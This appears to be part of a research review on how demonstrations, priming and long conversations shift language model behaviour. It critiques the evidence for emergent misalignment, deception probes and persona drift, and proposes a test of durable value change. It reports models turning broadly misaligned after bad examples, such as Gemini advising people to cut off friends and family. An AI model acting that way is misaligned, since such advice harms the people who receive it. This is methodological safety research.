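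Adding more questions to a study does not increase the number of models it samples. *GYROval* (2026) notes that the usual corrections for clustering need about 50 clusters, and that studies comparing models typically have 11 to 20. With so few, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Reporting each model separately is safer than generalising about language models from an average of six.

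### Priming experiments on models

Psychologists found that related words reliably affect each other, but social cues mostly don't affect behaviour. Researchers have now run both kinds of experiment on language models.

In *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024) measured how much more probable "The baker gave the cake to the lady" became after a sentence with the same structure than after one like "The girl gave the boy the ball". When the earlier sentence shared no words with the measured one, only 26% to 38% of the examples showed priming for both structures. Often, one of the two earlier sentences made both structures more likely.

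Part of this came from the measure. Both versions of the test sentence begin with "The baker gave the", so any change in the probability of those words counts as priming for one structure and against the other. Scoring only the words after that point weakened the opposition between the two structures but didn't remove it. Priming was stronger and more even across the two structures when the priming sentence and the test sentence shared words.

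Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested whether the effect appears in text that models write. Seven base models completed sentences such as "The student sent the". They used a given structure more often after an unrelated sentence with that structure than after no sentence, a sentence with the competing structure, or a sentence with neither. The competing structure is the hardest comparison. The classifier that labelled the completions agreed with human labels 86% to 90% of the time. For one model, though, the classifier was wrong about half the completions it labelled as the "to the lady" type, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

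In the word-repetition experiments in *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026), models classified 182 nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. By the fourth appearance, the log odds of the right answer had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in all seven base models. A rise of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150. The gain was the same however many words came in between.

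Most instruction-tuned models gained less than base models, and in five of the eight the gain shrank significantly as more words came in between. Two did worse on repeated words than on new ones. In a second task, filling gaps in sentences, priming was also stable in base models and faded in most tuned ones. Changing the wording of the instructions made no difference in the one pair of models that Ren and Wang checked.

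Much of this effect probably comes from copying rather than from word priming in the psychological sense. The history contained each noun together with the model's earlier answer, so the model could look up "tiger" and copy "living". When Ren and Wang replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models kept only about 15% of the gain, and seven of the eight tuned models did worse on repeated words. This makes the experiment closer to a test of demonstrations and carryover. It suggests that a demonstration's effect may last in a base model but fade in the assistant built from it, although fifteen two-line trials make a very short conversation.

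The closest equivalent to social priming is an experiment in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (Ong, 2026). Six older models played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before choosing, the model saw one of 60 images, 30 of kindness and 30 of selfishness, none relevant to the game. Each image was used for 200 choices.

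| Model | Defected after kind images | Defected after selfish images | Reported d | Recalculated d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.31 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 29.8% | 38.4% | 1.97 | 1.37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 63.2% | 73.3% | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column gives effect sizes calculated from Ong's published means and standard deviations. The effect sizes Ong reports are about 1.4 times as large, probably because of an extra factor of √2. Even the smaller values are misleading when compared with human effect sizes, because Ong's standard deviation measures variation between images after averaging 200 choices for each, which removes most of the noise. Qwen's effect would be only about 0.18 if each participant chose once, as in most social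 priming experiments.

Five of the six models responded to the content of the images, so social cues can affect models. But the effect was at most about 10 percentage points, and the presence of an image could matter more than what it showed. Pixtral defected 37% of the time with no image and 63% after kind images. When Qwen and Pixtral reasoned step by step first, the difference between kind and selfish images was no longer significant.

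Word-level effects are therefore better supported than social ones in models too. They appeared in every base model tested and in two kinds of task, and separate teams have found structural priming. The image effect comes from one study, and one model did not show it. It is also easier to explain than its human counterpart, since a model may treat a picture that comes with a question as relevant to the answer.

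Models can also reproduce human findings for the wrong reasons. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) ran 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project, on language models. The models mostly did not show the effects that had failed to replicate in people, and they showed some of the effects that had replicated. The models may have learned regularities in human behaviour, or they may have picked up the results from published accounts of the original studies and their replications in the training data.

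### Matching claims to evidence

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on human-like misalignment, such as deception, sycophancy and emergent misalignment, often claims more than its evidence supports. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

1. Behavioural evidence shows what a model does: in a given setting, with a given way of scoring, a behaviour occurs at a certain rate.
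2. Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has consequences in realistic use. If the claimed harm is to people, this usually requires data from people.
3. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour occurs, by changing the suspected cause and ruling out other explanations.

A study doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. Gupta and colleagues accept a feature of the prompt as a possible cause, so Liu and colleagues have causal evidence that continuation framing makes Gemini misaligned. They have only behavioural evidence for the further claim that Gemini takes on a misaligned character. For functional evidence, they would have to show that the advice to cut off friends and family misleads or harms people who receive it.

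Under the paper's checklist, researchers should define the behaviour in measurable terms and list two to five rival explanations, such as role-play, confusion or loss of ability. They should also add control cases that resemble the behaviour but aren't examples of it, vary the wording, compare the judge's ratings with human ratings and report where the effect disappears.

The paper's own experiments show why such controls matter. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material. Of its coherent answers to standard test questions, 5.9% counted as misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 4.5% after training on correct answers with a theme of excrement. A rate of 5% after harmful examples may therefore reflect the strangeness of the examples more than their harmfulness. Odd demonstrations in a prompt might not have the same effect,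 but few studies include them as a control.

The other experiment tested two probes that other researchers had built to detect deception in a model's internal state. The probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm or an actor reciting a line, but did much better on translated or paraphrased lies. A probe meant to show that demonstrations have changed a model's character could similarly be detecting the style of a role.

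Gupta and colleagues respond to the objection that waiting for strong evidence could delay action on catastrophic risks, as it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. They say behavioural evidence is enough to justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody describes it as settled. They agree with another objection, that exploratory work needs freedom, but want researchers to label such work as exploratory.

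A checklist can also lead researchers to run checks they don't need. The first paper on emergent misalignment only had to show that a surprising behaviour existed, and adding several judges and hundreds of human ratings would have delayed it without changing that conclusion. The checks matter much more when later studies reuse the same few questions and the same judge to claim, for example, that a remedy cuts misalignment by 10%.

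### How a measurement can mislead

Formatting can change results a lot. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models the same invented facts as plain text, prose, a table or text with headings and bullet points. No format was best for every model, and both rankings Eliav had predicted were wrong. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 percentage points between its best and worst formats. Moving a long list of rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

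These tests measured memory and obedience, so they don't show that values are equally sensitive. Liu and colleagues' gap also held up across four layouts. Eliav found that models mostly refused to answer near the limit of their usable context. A demonstrated behaviour could disappear from a long conversation for that reason, and a researcher who counted only the behaviour would mistake refusal for fading.

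Model judges are another source of error. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers in several ways, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Changing the judge from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini raised it from 3.7% to 8.0%. A slight change in the cutoff could matter even more. In another set of answers, 27% counted as misaligned when the cutoff was a score below 30, and 42% when it included 30 itself, because judges often give round numbers. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, removed this problem.

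A consistent judge affects comparisons much less than it affects absolute rates. If the judge catches a fraction s of the misaligned answers and correctly passes a fraction c of the others, then:

```
measured gap  =  true gap × (s + c − 1)
```

In Liu and colleagues' human check, s was 0.851 and c was 0.989, so the judge would shrink a true gap to 84% of its size. The 30-point gap they measured in finance would then correspond to a true gap of about 36 points. This assumes that the judge makes the same errors in both conditions. If it were more lenient towards answers given after documents, it could create a gap that wasn't there. Their blind human ratings are the best protection against that, and a second model judge also found more misalignment after demonstrations.

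Model versions are harder to control. A company can change the model behind a name, or withdraw it, and then nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Liu and colleagues recorded the date and raw output of each run for this reason. Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem, but companies rarely release the weights of their largest commercial models. A correct finding can also become outdated. The three-example prompt URIAL matched post-training on some models from 2023 but fell well behind on newer ones.

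Selective reporting is easy because model experiments are quick to run. A researcher can try 20 prompts in an afternoon, and if none has a real effect, there is still a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level. The choice of models can also mislead. A study of only Gemini would suggest that broad misalignment is a general property of chatbots, while a study of only GPT-5.5 would suggest that it doesn't occur. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends preregistering a few main comparisons, correcting for multiple tests, and choosing the sample size by the number of independent units.

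### Rating the main findings

The table rates ten findings on six criteria. "Several contexts" means independently chosen demonstrations, topics or conversations. For findings about fading, "dose" means the length of the conversation. "Unclear" under replication means it is uncertain whether another team has repeated the work.

| Finding | Matched controls | Several contexts | Several models | Dose response | Independent replication | Nulls reported | Main reason |
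|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues: more demonstrations produce more of the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Reproduces an earlier team's curve, but mostly with yes-or-no answers |
| Arora and colleagues: safety training suppresses behaviour more than it removes it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Clear in toy models, less direct in real ones |
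| Liu and colleagues: bad examples cause broad misalignment | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Strong in Gemini, weak or undetected elsewhere |
| Liu and colleagues: a system message prevents it | Yes | Partly | No | No | Unclear | None found | Complete success, but only in Gemini |
| Berczi and colleagues: harmless facts induce a persona | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No effect where there was no character to infer |
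| Geng and colleagues: debate changes opinions and actions | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Partly | No measure of how often answers change by chance |
| Canaverde and colleagues: models stop following rules over 50 turns | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Partly | StateTrack-Bench found almost no fading |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues: personas fade towards the default | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Leins and colleagues saw similar fading in another persona |
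| Simhi and colleagues: models repeat their previous behaviour | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Most of the effect vanished with questions in random order |
| Menon and colleagues: agents inherit drift | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Agents inherited investments as well as a history |

The effect of dose is the firmest finding. Like anchoring in people, it is large, immediate and closely related to its cue.

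Broad misalignment depends heavily on conditions, as defenders of priming said priming effects did. Unlike those defenders, Liu and colleagues identified an important condition, continuation framing, and tested it directly. Researchers don't yet know why Gemini is so much more susceptible than other models, so they can't predict which new model will behave the same way.

### A test of durable value change

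A convincing test would need to show that demonstrations changed what a model prioritises in several kinds of task, and that the change persisted through new text and opposing evidence. For example, the test could measure how the model weighs other people's safety against money.

1. Examples. The researchers write 20 separate sets of eight questions about home repairs. In each answer, the assistant recommends a cheaper repair that puts visitors or neighbours in danger.
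2. Comparison conditions. The model also answers with no examples, with the same reckless answers presented as documents, with eight odd but harmless answers, and with eight careful ones.
3. Test questions. There are 120 scenarios about subjects other than home repairs, such as school trips and food stalls. They are divided equally between giving advice, choosing between two outcomes, writing a recommendation for a committee and placing an order with a tool. The dangerous option saves $100, $10,000 or $1 million, chosen at random.
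4. Durability. The researchers test separate copies of each conversation at four points: right after the examples, after an unrelated document of 20,000 tokens, after eight careful counter-demonstrations, and after deleting the examples but keeping ten replies about gardening that the model wrote while they were present. The condition with no examples goes through the same steps.
5. Scoring. Every task ends in a choice that ordinary software can read, such as a letter or an order, so the main result doesn't depend on a model judge. Refusals count separately.

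Varying how much money the dangerous option saves helps to distinguish a model whose values have changed from one playing a role. If the model now cares less about safety relative to money, the smallest saving for which it accepts danger should fall by a similar amount in every task. A model playing a reckless character might choose the dangerous option regardless of how much it saves.

The number of example sets matters more than the number of answers. In Liu and colleagues' finance experiment, the effects of ten sets spanned 30 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10 between sets. Suppose the effect also varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the model answers each question once with each set, that makes 2,400 answers per condition, and the standard error of the effect is:

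```
√( 30²/120  +  10²/20  +  2.1 )  ≈  3.8 percentage points
```

The 2.1 is the remaining noise from individual answers. This design would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 11 points in a single model. Using one set of examples 20 times would give the same number of answers, but the standard error would be 10.5 points, and the effect would have to be about 29 points for the same chance of detection.

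Before collecting data, the researchers would publish the three main comparisons they planned for each model: the effect right after the examples, after the document and after the counter-demonstrations. They would call the result a value change only if dangerous choices increased in all four tasks, and a durable value change only if at least half the effect remained after the document and some of it remained after the counter-demonstrations. If the odd but harmless answers had the same effect as the reckless ones, the cause would be disruption rather than recklessness. They would report the test after deletion separately, because it measures what the model's own replies preserve.

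The test should cover models from at least four developers, including two with downloadable weights, and the researchers should publish the results for every model. A second team with no stake in the outcome should then write its own 20 sets of examples and repeat the test.
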